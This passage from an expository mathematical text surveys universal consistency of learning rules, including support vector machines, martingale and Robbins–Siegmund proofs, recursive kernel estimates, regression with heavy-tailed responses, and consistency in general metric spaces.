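$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,1-Y_if(X_i))+\lambda_n\|f\|^2,$$

and it classifies $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. The first term is the average hinge loss. The norm $\|f\|$ belongs to a space of functions built from a kernel, and it is large for functions that vary rapidly. The whole expression is convex in $f$, so a computer can find its minimum to any desired precision. Ingo Steinwart proved in 2002 that such machines are universally consistent for suitable kernels and penalties.

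With the Gaussian kernel, a short proof combines the ideas of this section with those of the stability proofs:

1. Because of the penalty, the minimum cannot move far when one of the $n$ loss terms changes. Replacing one example changes $f$ by at most $1/(\lambda_nn)$ at every input, so the expected hinge loss on new data changes by at most the same amount.
2. By the bounded differences inequality, the expected hinge loss exceeds its mean over data sets by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\lambda_n^2t^2}$.
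3. The same stability shows that the training loss is at most $1/(\lambda_nn)$ too low on average. For any fixed function $f_0$ in the space, the mean hinge loss on new data is therefore at most the hinge loss of $f_0$ plus $\lambda_n\|f_0\|^2+1/(\lambda_nn)$. Functions in the space can come as close as desired, on average, to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible hinge loss.
4. The excess risk is at most the excess hinge loss. Where $f(x)$ has the wrong sign, the expected hinge loss at $x$ is at least 1, the value for $f(x)=0$. The lowest possible value is $2\min(\eta(x),1-\eta(x))$, and the difference, $|2\eta(x)-1|$, is exactly the excess error at $x$.

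The mean converges if $\lambda_n\to0$ and $n\lambda_n\to\infty$, which gives weak universal consistency. The probabilities in step 2 have a finite sum if $n\lambda_n^2/\log n\to\infty$, which gives strong universal consistency. All three conditions hold for $\lambda_n=n^{-1/4}$, but the third fails for $\lambda_n=n^{-1/2}$, so the proof then gives only weak consistency.

| Method | What training must achieve | Universal consistency |
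|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of step functions (Farago and Lugosi) | fewest training errors, exactly | strong |
| One hidden layer, any sigmoid, bounded output weights (Devroye and colleagues) | lowest absolute error, exactly | weak, or strong under an extra condition on the weights |
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | lowest penalised hinge loss, which is computable | weak, or strong with a larger penalty |
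| Many deep networks side by side (Drews and Kohler) | a set number of gradient descent steps | weak |
| Networks of width or depth at least $n$ (Ko and Huo) | lowest logistic loss, exactly | strong according to the theorem, but the justification is doubtful |

The block conversion can strengthen the result for gradient descent. For labels 0 and 1, the excess risk of the plug-in classifier is at most twice the square root of the integrated squared error, so the classifier from the estimate of Drews and Kohler is weakly universally consistent. If we train it separately on each block, with fresh random weights, and keep the classifier with the fewest held-out errors, we get a strongly universally consistent rule that uses only gradient descent and counting. The rule is hardly practical, because in the plane $n^4\log n$ is about 460 million even for a block of 100 examples, and each block would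 need its own collection of networks.

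## Proofs by martingales: rules updated one example at a time

The stability and error-counting proofs bound the probability of a large error at each sample size and then add up the bounds. A martingale proof compares the rule at each sample size with the rule at the next, so it suits rules that make a small correction after every example.

A sequence of random variables is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value. For the excess risk this means

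$$\mathbf{E}\{\Delta_{n+1}\mid D_n\}\le\Delta_n\quad\text{for every }n.$$

Doob proved that every nonnegative supermartingale converges almost surely. The proof uses an imaginary trader who buys one unit whenever the sequence falls below $a$ and sells it once the sequence rises above $b>a$. Each completed trade earns at least $b-a$. A unit still held at the end has lost at most $a$, because the sequence never falls below zero. Since trading in a supermartingale has no positive expected gain, the expected number of rises from below $a$ to above $b$ is at most $a/(b-a)$. Therefore, with probability one, the sequence cannot oscillate forever between any two levels.

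If the rule is also weakly consistent, the excess risk tends to zero in probability, so its almost sure limit must be zero. The argument needs no rate of convergence.

When the label is a function of the input, the risk of the memorising rule on the integers is a supermartingale. A new example can correct a prediction but never make a correct one wrong, so the risk never rises on any sample path. With noisy labels, however, no universally consistent rule has a risk that is a supermartingale under every distribution. Suppose every input is the same point and $Y=1$ with probability 0.7. A consistent rule must predict 1 after some string of labels. Its excess risk is then zero, and a nonnegative supermartingale that reaches zero stays there, so the rule must predict 1 after every continuation of the string. But the same string also has positive probability when $Y=1$ with probability 0.3, and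 the rule is then inconsistent because it keeps predicting 1 when it should predict 0.

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

A useful theorem must therefore allow the expected next value to exceed the present one by a little. Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved such a theorem in 1971. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem*, state it for nonnegative random variables $X_n,A_n,B_n,C_n$ with finite means, whose values are known at step $n$. If

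$$\mathbf{E}\{X_{n+1}\mid\text{the first }n\text{ steps}\}\le(1+A_n)X_n-B_n+C_n$$

and the sums of the $A_n$ and of the $C_n$ are finite almost surely, then $X_n$ converges almost surely and the sum of the $B_n$ is finite.

The proof is short if $A_n=0$ and the $C_n$ are fixed numbers. Adding all future errors to $X_n$ gives $Z_n=X_n+\sum_{m\ge n}C_m$, whose expected next value is at most $Z_n-B_n$. So $Z_n$ is a nonnegative supermartingale and converges. The added sum tends to zero, so $X_n$ converges too. The expected total of the $B_n$ is at most the initial mean of $Z_n$. If the $A_n$ are not zero, dividing $X_n$ by the product of the earlier factors $1+A_m$ removes the growth terms.

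The earlier example of independent failures shows why the $C_n$ need a finite sum. Each failure raises the excess risk from 0 to 0.1. If the failure at step $n$ has probability $1/n^2$, the expected next excess is $0.1/(n+1)^2$ whatever happened before, so the theorem applies with $C_n=0.1/(n+1)^2$. If the probability is $1/n$, the same calculation gives $C_n=0.1/(n+1)$, which has an infinite sum, and failures recur forever.

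Neri and Powell point out that the theorem cannot give a general rate, because supermartingales can converge arbitrarily slowly. They instead bound how far one must look to find a long stable stretch. For example, if a nonnegative supermartingale has initial mean about 1 and we fix a sequence of non-overlapping ranges of steps in advance, then on at least one of the first eight million or so ranges, the values vary by 0.1 or more with probability below 5%. The ranges can be of any length.

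### Stochastic gradient steps for least squares

Consider predicting a response $Y$ by a linear function $w\cdot x$, with mean squared error $Q(w)=\mathbf{E}(w\cdot X-Y)^2$. Stochastic gradient descent starts at $w_0=0$ and uses each new example once:

$$w_{n+1}=w_n-\alpha_n\,(w_n\cdot X_{n+1}-Y_{n+1})\,X_{n+1}.$$

The step sizes $\alpha_n$ are positive, with $\sum\alpha_n=\infty$ and $\sum\alpha_n^2<\infty$, as for $\alpha_n=1/(n+1)$. Suppose that $\|X\|\le1$ and $Y^2$ has a finite mean. Let $w^*$ minimise $Q$, let $Q^*$ be the minimum, and write $e_n=Q(w_n)-Q^*$. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem shows in four steps that $e_n\to0$ almost surely:

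1. With $H=\mathbf{E}XX^{\top}$, the excess is $e_n=(w_n-w^*)^{\top}H(w_n-w^*)$. The average correction at $w_n$, before multiplication by the step size, is $-H(w_n-w^*)$. Let $G_n$ be its squared length.
2. Expanding the quadratic and averaging over the new example gives
$$\mathbf{E}\{e_{n+1}\mid D_n\}\le e_n-2\alpha_nG_n+\alpha_n^2(Q^*+e_n).$$
The middle term is the average progress. The last one bounds the effect of noise, because the mean squared length of a step is at most $\alpha_n^2Q(w_n)$ and no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds 1.
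3. This is the inequality in the theorem, with $A_n=\alpha_n^2$, $B_n=2\alpha_nG_n$ and $C_n=\alpha_n^2Q^*$. So $e_n$ converges almost surely, and $\sum\alpha_nG_n$ is finite.
4. If $\lambda$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $H$, then $G_n\ge\lambda e_n$. A positive limit for $e_n$ would make $\sum\alpha_nG_n$ infinite, so the limit is zero.

If $X$ is always 1 and $\alpha_n=1/(n+1)$, then $w_n$ is the average of the first $n$ responses, and the result is the strong law of large numbers for variables with finite variance.

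Both conditions on the step sizes matter. Let $X$ always be 1. If $Y$ is also always 1 and $\alpha_n=1/(n+2)^2$, the steps shrink too fast and $w_n$ converges to $1/2$ instead of 1. With a constant step of 0.1 and fair coin tosses as responses, $w_n$ keeps fluctuating around $1/2$ with a standard deviation of about 0.115.

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the same argument for general objectives. The objective must be bounded below, and its gradient must not change too abruptly. The distribution of the data must be such that the variance of the gradient from one example grows at most in proportion to one plus the excess. The objective then converges almost surely, and the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero along the way. The limit need not be the minimum unless the objective satisfies a further condition such as strong convexity, meaning that the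 objective curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic.

For step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the squares have an infinite sum, so the four steps above no longer prove almost sure convergence. Weissmann still shows convergence in mean for convex objectives and noise of bounded variance: the expected excess of a weighted average of the iterates tends to zero at the rate $(\log n)/\sqrt n$.

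None of these results establishes universal consistency, because the best linear predictor may be far worse than the regression function. A universally consistent recursion has to update a whole function.

### Recursive kernel estimates

An early recursive classifier shows the cost of the martingale method. Watanabe (1974), in *On convergences of asymptotically optimal discriminant functions for pattern classification problems*, estimates the function $q$ that equals the density of inputs with label 1 minus that of inputs with label 0, each multiplied by the probability of its label. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 where $q$ is positive. Starting from $q_0=0$, each example shifts the estimate towards a bump of area 1 at the new input, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0:

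$$q_{n+1}(x)=(1-\alpha_{n+1})\,q_n(x)+\alpha_{n+1}\frac{2Y_{n+1}-1}{h_{n+1}^d}K\Big(\frac{x-X_{n+1}}{h_{n+1}}\Big).$$

If both densities are continuous and $\alpha_n=1/n$, the risk converges in mean to the Bayes error when $nh_n^d\to\infty$. For almost sure convergence, Watanabe requires $\sum 1/(n^2h_n^d)<\infty$, so that the error terms in an almost-supermartingale inequality have a finite sum. Choosing $h_n^d=(\log n)/n$ satisfies the first condition but not the second.

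The stronger condition comes from the method of proof. With $\alpha_n=1/n$, the estimate is an average of $n$ kernel terms, so the stability argument for kernel density estimates applies and gives almost sure convergence whenever $nh_n^d\to\infty$.

Pál Révész proposed a recursion for the regression function itself in 1973. It moves the estimate near the new input towards the new response:

$$m_{n+1}(x)=m_n(x)+\alpha_{n+1}K\Big(\frac{x-X_{n+1}}{h_{n+1}}\Big)\big(Y_{n+1}-m_n(x)\big).$$

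Györfi and Walk study the strong universal consistency of a recursive regression estimate (*On the strong universal consistency of a recursive regression estimate*, 1997). A regression estimate is strongly universally consistent if its integrated squared error tends to zero almost surely for every distribution in which $Y^2$ has a finite mean (Walk, *Strong universal consistency of smooth kernel regression estimates*, 2005). For labels 0 and 1, the plug-in inequality then implies that the resulting classifier is also strongly universally consistent.

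Devroye and Wagner's semi-recursive estimate keeps two running sums at each $x$ instead of one value. If the kernel is the indicator of the unit ball, example $i$ counts at $x$ when $\|x-X_i\|\le h_i$, where $h_i$ is the bandwidth when the example arrived. The first example always counts. The estimate is the average response among the examples that count, and later changes of bandwidth don't affect whether an old example counts. *Weak and strong universal consistency of semi-recursive kernel and partitioning regression estimates* (Györfi, Kohler and Walk, 1998) also covers a version that uses cells instead of balls.

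Walk (2009), in *Strong Laws of Large Numbers and Nonparametric Estimation*, gives conditions under which the kernel version of the estimate is strongly universally consistent in the sense above. The bandwidths $h_n$ must decrease to zero with $\sum h_n^d=\infty$, and the kernel must be symmetric, integrable and within constant factors of a nonincreasing function of distance that is positive near zero.

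For labels 0 and 1 and the unit-ball kernel, the Robbins–Siegmund theorem gives a short proof. Fix $x$, let $p_i$ be the probability that example $i$ counts there, and let $s_n=1+p_2+\dots+p_n$ be the expected number that count. Let $U_n$ be the number of 1s among the counted examples from the second onwards, minus its expected value, divided by $s_n$. Then

$$\mathbf{E}\{U_{n+1}^2\mid D_n\}\le U_n^2-\frac{p_{n+1}}{s_{n+1}}U_n^2+\frac{p_{n+1}}{s_{n+1}^2}.$$

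The ratios $p_n/s_n$ act as step sizes. Their sum is infinite if $s_n\to\infty$, while the sum of $p_n/s_n^2$ is at most 1. So $U_n\to0$ almost surely, and by the same argument the actual count divided by $s_n$ tends to 1.

At almost every $x$, the probability of a small ball is at least a positive constant times $h^d$, so $s_n$ tends to infinity if $\sum h_n^d=\infty$. The average of $\eta$ over shrinking balls also tends to $\eta(x)$ at almost every $x$. The estimate therefore converges at almost every $x$ with probability one, and strong consistency follows by dominated convergence.

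In this proof, the number of examples that count may grow arbitrarily slowly, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour estimates need $k/\log\log n\to\infty$ for almost sure convergence at a point. The difference is that once an example counts at $x$ in the semi-recursive estimate, it always counts there, as when ties go to the lowest index.

The disadvantage is that the estimate never discards old, distant examples. Suppose $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $h_n=1/n$, which is too small for an ordinary kernel rule. After a million examples, about 28 on average contribute to the estimate at $x=1/2$, and half of them are among the first 1,000.

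### Rules whose expected risk never increases

Taking expectations in the supermartingale inequality gives $\mathbf{E}L_{n+1}\le\mathbf{E}L_n$. In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a rule "smart" if this weaker inequality holds for every distribution and every $n$. They showed that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is not smart, because its expected risk can be higher with two examples than with one. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart.

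Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved the conjecture with a rule that votes within cells. If the cells are fixed and each vote with an even number of labels drops one, more examples never raise the expected risk. But a consistent rule has to split its cells, and splitting can raise the expected risk. Suppose a tenth of the inputs have label 1 with probability 0.3, and the others always have label 0. The Bayes error is 0.03. A majority vote among three examples from the whole space has expected risk 0.0325. If the rule separates the two regions and has five examples in each, the vote in the small region picks label 1 with probability 0.163, and the expected risk rises to 0.0365.

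The danger arises when one label is rare in a cell, since a vote over the whole cell is then almost always right. Pestov's rule therefore splits only cells with a sufficient mixture of labels:

1. It maps the input space onto a circle and uses arcs as cells. It changes its classifier only at preset sample sizes $n_1<n_2<\dots$
2. At size $n_k$ it uses one block of examples to estimate the share of 1s in each arc. It splits an arc only if this share lies between $\epsilon_k$ and $1-\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k\to0$. Earlier inputs, without their labels, serve as the cutting points.
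3. A separate block of examples determines the majority label in each arc. If some arc contains too few examples for the test or the vote, the rule keeps its old classifier.

If the true share is well away from 0 and 1, large enough blocks ensure that no split raises the expected risk. If the share is close to 0 or 1, the test sometimes wrongly permits a split, but so rarely that the benefit of the extra votes when the arc is not split outweighs the harm. Arcs in which every label is the same never need splitting. The rule is deterministic and works in very general input spaces, though Pestov describes it as too slow for practical use.

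A decreasing expected risk does not imply almost sure convergence. If a rule fails at step $n$ with probability $1/n$, independently of other steps, and has excess risk $0.1$ when it fails and zero otherwise, its mean excess risk $0.1/n$ decreases at every step, but infinitely many failures occur almost surely. The supermartingale inequality excludes this example because it requires the expected next risk to be no greater than the current risk after every possible data set, including those where the current excess risk is zero.

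Pestov defines and proves consistency only in expectation, or equivalently in probability. But several of the lemmas hold almost surely, and one more step gives strong universal consistency. With probability one, the rule updates its classifier at every $n_k$ from some $k$ on, and the average of $\eta$ over the arc containing $x$ tends to $\eta(x)$ at almost every $x$. At update $k$ there are at most $k$ arcs, each with at least $a_k$ voting examples, where $a_k$ grows at least as fast as $k^2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share of 1s in some arc differs from the average of $\eta$ over that arc by more than $\epsilon$ is at most about $2ke^{-2a_k\epsilon^2}$. These probabilities are summable over $k$, so the estimated shares converge to $\eta$ on average over $x$ along almost every sample path. The classifier does not change between updates, so its risk converges to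 the Bayes error along the whole path.

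## Regression with unbounded responses

Classification labels are 0 or 1, but a regression response, such as the size of an insurance claim, may have no upper limit. Changing one response by $y$ can change the integrated error $J_n$ of the $k$-nearest-neighbour estimate by about $y/n$. If $|Y|\le M$, then $y$ is at most $2M$. Without such a bound, changing one response can change $J_n$ by any amount, so the bounded differences inequality no longer applies and the stability proofs fail.

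The regression function $\eta(x)$ exists whenever $|Y|$ has a finite mean, so a natural goal is that $J_n$ tends to zero almost surely for every such distribution. Stone's conditions $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$ are enough for convergence in probability. In 1994, Devroye and colleagues proved almost sure convergence under the additional condition $k/\log n\to\infty$.

The modes of convergence are no longer equivalent. Suppose $X$ has a density, $Y$ is independent of $X$, and $\mathbf{P}\{Y>y\}=y^{-3/2}$ for $y\ge1$. Then $Y$ has mean 3 and infinite variance, and $\eta(x)=3$ everywhere. The probability that some response among the first $n$ exceeds $10n$ is about $0.03/\sqrt n$, and such a response typically raises $J_n$ to about 10. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so $J_n$ does not converge completely for any choice of $k$. It still converges almost surely under the 1994 conditions.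 As with the heavy-tailed averages earlier, one extreme value keeps $J_n$ large over a long run of sample sizes, but almost surely only finitely many such runs occur.

### Györfi's reduction

The 1994 proof uses a result that László Györfi published in 1991. Let $N_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ examples nearest to $x$. The estimate is strongly consistent for every response with a finite mean absolute value if two conditions hold:

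1. $J_n\to0$ almost surely whenever $Y$ is bounded.
2. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every distribution with $\mathbf{E}|Y|<\infty$, almost surely
$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\,\frac1k\int\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}|Y_i|\,\mu(dx)\le c\,\mathbf{E}|Y|.$$

To see why, let $Y^L$ equal $Y$ if $|Y|\le L$ and 0 otherwise. Write $\eta^L$ for its regression function and $\eta_n^L$ for the estimate from the truncated responses. Then

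$$J_n\le\int|\eta_n^L-\eta^L|\,d\mu+\int|\eta_n-\eta_n^L|\,d\mu+\int|\eta^L-\eta|\,d\mu.$$

The first integral tends to zero by condition 1. Condition 2, applied to the removed part $Y-Y^L$, bounds the limit superior of the second by $c\,\mathbf{E}|Y-Y^L|$. The third is at most $\mathbf{E}|Y-Y^L|$. Hence

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}J_n\le(c+1)\,\mathbf{E}|Y-Y^L|$$

almost surely. The left-hand side does not depend on $L$, and the right-hand side tends to zero as $L$ grows, so $J_n\to0$.

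In the heavy-tailed example, truncation at $L=100$ removes one response in a thousand but a tenth of the mean. The responses above $L$ contribute $3/\sqrt L$ to the mean. With $L=10{,}000$, truncation removes one response in a million and 1% of the mean. The remaining responses are bounded, so the exponential inequalities apply to them, and a crude bound on the total size of the removed part is enough.

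Condition 2 resembles the first condition of Stone's theorem, which bounds the same kind of total in expectation. For nearest neighbours, the cone argument gives that bound for every $k$. Strong consistency requires the total to be bounded along almost every sample path.

### Where the logarithm enters

For inputs with a density, let $A_i$ be the set of inputs that have example $i$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Exchanging the sum and the integral turns the total weight into

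$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^n|Y_i|\,\mu(A_i).$$

Every input has exactly $k$ neighbours, so the masses $\mu(A_i)$ add up to $k$ and their average is $k/n$. If no mass exceeds $ck/n$, the weighted sum of the $|Y_i|$ is at most $c$ times their average. That average tends to $\mathbf{E}|Y|$ by the strong law of large numbers, and condition 2 follows.

It remains to bound all $n$ masses at once:

1. Cover the space around $X_i$ with a fixed number of narrow cones that have their tips at $X_i$. In each cone, mark the part that is closer to $X_i$ than the $k$-th nearest example in that cone. By the geometry of cones, the marked parts together contain $A_i$.
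2. A marked part can have mass above $2k/n$ only if a fixed region of mass $2k/n$, the part of the cone nearest to $X_i$, contains fewer than $k$ of the other examples. The expected number there is about $2k$, so a binomial tail bound gives a probability of at most about $e^{-(1-\ln 2)k}\approx e^{-0.307k}$.
3. For each cone direction, the probability that this happens for any of the $n$ examples is at most about $n\,e^{-0.307k}$. These bounds have a finite sum over $n$ if $k/\log n\to\infty$.

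The first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, every $\mu(A_i)$ is eventually at most $2k/n$ times the number of cones. For $n=10{,}000$, the bound in step 3 is about $5\cdot10^{-10}$ when $k=100$, but it is about 22 when $k=20$, which is too large to be useful.

The argument proves slightly more than the theorem. Replacing $2k/n$ by $Mk/n$ changes the exponent from $0.307k$ to $(M-1-\ln M)k$, which can be made as large a multiple of $k$ as desired by choosing $M$ large. Since condition 2 allows any constant $c$, $k$ only needs to be at least some fixed multiple of $\log n$.

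### Is the logarithm necessary?

Devroye and colleagues do not show that the condition is necessary. Walk still includes it in the nearest-neighbour theorem of his 2009 survey. In *On the strong universal consistency of local averaging regression estimates*, Hansmann, Kohler and Walk (2018) remove logarithms for other estimates but refer to the 1994 paper for nearest neighbours. Whether the nearest-neighbour rule needs the condition therefore seems to be an open question.

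The condition seems to come from the method of proof. If $k$ grows more slowly than $\log n$, some sets $A_i$ can have mass much larger than $k/n$, so the uniform bound fails. But this is a problem only if the same examples also have very large responses.

Suppose the responses are independent of the inputs, as in the heavy-tailed example. Given the inputs, the total weight then has mean exactly $\mathbf{E}|Y|$ for every $k$. The cones also show that the mean of $\mu(A_i)^2$ is at most a constant times $k^2/n^2$. If we replace responses above $n$ in absolute value by 0, the variance of the total given the inputs is on average at most a constant times

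$$\frac1n\,\mathbf{E}\{Y^2\mathbf{1}(|Y|\le n)\}.$$

In the example this quantity is about $3/\sqrt n$. Its sum over the sizes $n=2,4,8,\dots$ is finite for every response with $\mathbf{E}|Y|<\infty$, and almost surely the truncation matters at only finitely many of these sizes. Condition 2 therefore holds along these sizes, and $J_n\to0$ almost surely along them under Stone's conditions alone. This argument does not cover the sizes in between or responses that depend on the inputs.

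### Kernel and partitioning estimates

Györfi's 1991 paper also proved strong consistency for a modified partitioning estimate, which averages the responses within cells, for every response with a finite mean absolute value. The result required the cell width $h_n$ to satisfy $nh_n^d/\log n\to\infty$. Later work on kernel and partitioning estimates removed the logarithm from this condition by calculating variances instead of bounding every example's influence.

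Hansmann and colleagues study the usual kernel estimate, which is a weighted average of the responses. They assume that the kernel is bounded, vanishes outside some ball and stays above a positive constant near the origin. They also require that $h_n\to0$, that $nh_n^d\to\infty$, and that the ratio of the largest to the smallest bandwidth among $h_n,\dots,h_{2n}$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. Bandwidths $h_n=n^{-a}$ with $0<ad<1$ meet all three requirements.

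Their proof of condition 2 adapts Nasrollah Etemadi's 1981 proof of the strong law of large numbers. For nonnegative responses, it replaces $Y_i$ by 0 if $Y_i>i$, so the cut-off rises with $i$. Over the entire infinite sequence, the expected number of responses this changes is at most $\sum_i\mathbf{P}\{Y>i\}\le\mathbf{E}Y$. In the heavy-tailed example, the expected number is about 2.6, whereas a fixed cut-off changes infinitely many responses.

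For sample sizes between $2^j$ and $2^{j+1}$, the proof then bounds the estimate from above by a ratio whose numerator includes all the examples up to $2^{j+1}$ and whose denominator counts only the first $2^j$. The condition on the bandwidths keeps the neighbourhoods at sample sizes $2^j$ and $2^{j+1}$ comparable. This leaves only one bound to control for each $j$, and the variances of these bounds have a finite sum.

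The same method works for partitions in which later cells subdivide earlier ones, provided each cell splits into at most a fixed number of cells when the sample size doubles.

Kernels with unbounded support, such as the Gaussian, cause a further difficulty. Far from all the data, every weight is tiny, but dividing the weights by their sum can give nearly all the weight to the nearest example. In 2005, Walk avoided this by keeping the denominator above a fixed positive number, which makes the estimate close to zero far from the data. He first shows that the running averages of the total weight converge almost surely. A classical theorem of Robert Schmidt then implies that the total weight itself converges, because it cannot fall too quickly between nearby sample sizes. In 2018, Hansmann and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the Gaussian kernel with the ordinary denominator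 is strongly universally consistent.

### Squared error

Most of these later theorems concern the integrated squared error and responses with $\mathbf{E}Y^2<\infty$. Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, gives the reason: for any function $f$,

$$\mathbf{E}(f(X)-Y)^2=\int(f-\eta)^2\,d\mu+\mathbf{E}(\eta(X)-Y)^2,$$

so the integrated squared error is exactly the excess over the lowest possible mean squared prediction error.

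The reduction carries over with little change. When nonnegative weights sum to one, the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. The squared effect of the removed responses is therefore at most the weighted sum of their squares, and condition 2 applies to those squares because they have a finite mean. Walk states the reduction for the integral of $|\eta_n-\eta|^p$ with any $p\ge1$ and $\mathbf{E}|Y|^p<\infty$. For nearest neighbours, the strong law applies to the $Y_i^2$ instead of the $|Y_i|$. The stronger moment condition does not remove the logarithm from the theorem.

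| Estimate | Conditions besides $k\to\infty$, $k/n\to0$ or $h_n\to0$, $nh_n^d\to\infty$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ nearest neighbours | $k/\log n\to\infty$ | Devroye and colleagues |
| Kernel with bounded support, positive near the origin | bandwidths between $n$ and $2n$ within a bounded factor | Hansmann and colleagues |
| Smooth kernel, such as the Gaussian, with a minimum denominator | $h_n$ decreasing, with steps at most of order $h_n/n$ | Walk |

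All three results give almost sure convergence of the integrated squared error for every distribution with $\mathbf{E}Y^2<\infty$.

### A strong law at almost every input

If every input is the same point and ties go to the lowest index, almost sure convergence of the nearest-neighbour estimate is Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers, which requires only a finite mean. A 2002 book by Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk listed as an open problem whether a finite mean is also enough for the estimate to converge at almost every input in general.

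Walk (2006) proves in *A universal strong law of large numbers for conditional expectations* that, for every distribution with $\mathbf{E}|Y|<\infty$, almost surely $\eta_n(x)\to\eta(x)$ at almost every $x$. The theorem assumes that $k$ never decreases and grows like $n^\beta$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Ties can go to the lowest index or be broken at random.

The 1994 conditions do not guarantee almost sure convergence at a fixed $x$. In the heavy-tailed example, let $k$ be $(\log_2 n)^2$, rounded down. Example $n$ is among the $k$ nearest to $x$ on arrival with probability $k/n$, independently for different $n$. Its response exceeds $Ck$ with probability $(Ck)^{-3/2}$. Both events occur with probability about $C^{-3/2}/(n\log_2 n)$, and the sum of these probabilities over $n$ diverges. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, for every $C$ the estimate at $x$ exceeds $C$ infinitely often,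 although $\eta(x)=3$. The integrated error still tends to zero almost surely, because $k/\log n\to\infty$. If $k$ grows like $n^\beta$, the corresponding sum is finite.

The proof in Walk's preprint has a gap. According to one of its lemmas, the probability that a fixed point $x$ is exactly the $k$-th nearest neighbour of a random input is at most $\gamma_d/n$, where $\gamma_d$ is a number of cones. This bound can fail on the line, where $\gamma_1=2$. Let $x=0$, and let each input be equally likely to lie just above 1 or just above 1,000. With $n=1{,}001$ and $k=501$, the probability is about 0.0126, but the lemma's bound is about 0.002.

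One can prove the theorem without this lemma, at least when the inputs have a density. The proof compares the neighbours of $x$ with the examples in two fixed balls around $x$, one with slightly more mass than $k/n$ and one with slightly less. Since $k$ grows like a power of $n$, the $k$-th neighbour almost surely lies between the two boundaries once $n$ is large enough. The sums over the fixed balls have independent terms, and the cone lemma bounds their variances well enough to apply Etemadi's method.

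For kernel estimates, the known pointwise results require somewhat more than a finite mean. Walk proves convergence at almost every $x$ for bandwidths $h_n=cn^{-a}$ with $0<ad<1$ if $|Y|\log^+|Y|$ has a finite mean, where $\log^+$ is the positive part of the logarithm. Kozek, Leslie and Schuster had assumed a slightly stronger moment condition in *On a universal strong law of large numbers for conditional expectations*. Among responses with a finite mean, Walk's condition excludes only those whose mean is only just finite, such as those with $\mathbf{P}\{Y>y\}$ close to $1/(y\ln^2y)$ for large $y$. In his survey, he says it is an open question whether a finite mean is enough for the usual kernel and partitioning estimates. He had already shown in *Strong universal pointwise consistency of recursive regression estimates* (2001) that it is enough for the recursive versions.

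## General metric spaces

The proofs in the earlier sections use the geometry of $\mathbb{R}^d$, where only finitely many grid cells of a given size meet a bounded region and a fixed number of narrow cones covers the space around a point. But inputs can be curves, images or strings of text, for which a user may have only a distance $\rho(x,z)$. A set with a distance $\rho$ is a metric space if $\rho$ is symmetric, is zero exactly when $x=z$, and satisfies the triangle inequality.

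### Essentially separable spaces

A metric space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The points with rational coordinates do this in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The space of square-integrable functions on an interval is also separable, although it has infinitely many dimensions. A space is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it puts all its probability on a separable subset.

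Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019) prove in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces* that a universally consistent rule exists exactly when the space is essentially separable. The condition is the same for weak and strong consistency because held-out selection turns a weakly universally consistent rule into a strongly universally consistent one.

Whether any space fails the condition is a question about set theory. One example to test is $[0,1]$ with distance 1 between any two different points. This space is not separable, because a countable set comes close only to its own members. Every single point is an open ball, so every subset is open and a distribution must assign it a probability. If a distribution puts all its probability on countably many points, those points form a separable set. The space therefore fails the condition only if some distribution defined on all subsets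 gives every single point probability zero. The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ cannot be extended to all subsets and remain invariant under shifts, but nobody has ruled out other distributions.

Such a distribution exists on some set if and only if there is a "real-valued measurable cardinal", a very large kind of infinity. The standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists, provided they are consistent, and most set theorists believe they cannot disprove it either. If none exists, every metric space is essentially separable. The continuum hypothesis guarantees this at least for metric spaces with no more points than the real line.

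Hanneke and colleagues show that universal consistency is impossible if such a distribution $\mu$ does exist. Their argument has two cases. In the first, the smallest such cardinal is no larger than the number of real numbers. There is then a family of labellings, any two of which disagree with probability at least some $\epsilon>0$, that is large enough for a distribution of the same kind to pick one at random while giving each probability zero. For a fixed infinite sequence of inputs, a sample of size $n$ has only $2^n$ possible label strings, so a deterministic rule can output only countably many classifiers over all sample sizes. Each classifier is within less than $\epsilon/2$ of at most one labelling, and countably many labellings have total probability zero. The risk is therefore at least $\epsilon/2$ at every sample size, although $L^*=0$. This cannot happen in a separable space,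 because countably many classifiers can approximate every labelling.

In the second case, $\mu$ gives every set probability 0 or 1, and the proof uses two distributions. Under both, the label is 1 with probability $2/3$, and inputs with label 0 come from $\mu$. Inputs with label 1 also come from $\mu$ under the first distribution, but come from another measure $\nu$ under the second. The best prediction for inputs from $\mu$ is therefore 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. Hanneke and colleagues choose $\nu$ so that the rule predicts 1 on inputs from $\mu$ equally often, on average, under both distributions. The expected excess risk is then at least $1/6$ at infinitely many sample sizes under at least one of the two distributions.

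### OptiNet

The positive half of the theorem needs a rule that works in every essentially separable space. Hanneke and colleagues call theirs OptiNet:

1. For each distance $\gamma$ between two training inputs, it selects a $\gamma$-net. This is a set of training inputs at least $\gamma$ apart to which no further training input can be added. It also considers a net with a single point.
2. It assigns every input to the nearest point of the net, which divides the space into cells, and takes a majority vote among the examples in each cell.
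3. Of the resulting classifiers, it keeps the one with the smallest upper bound on its risk.

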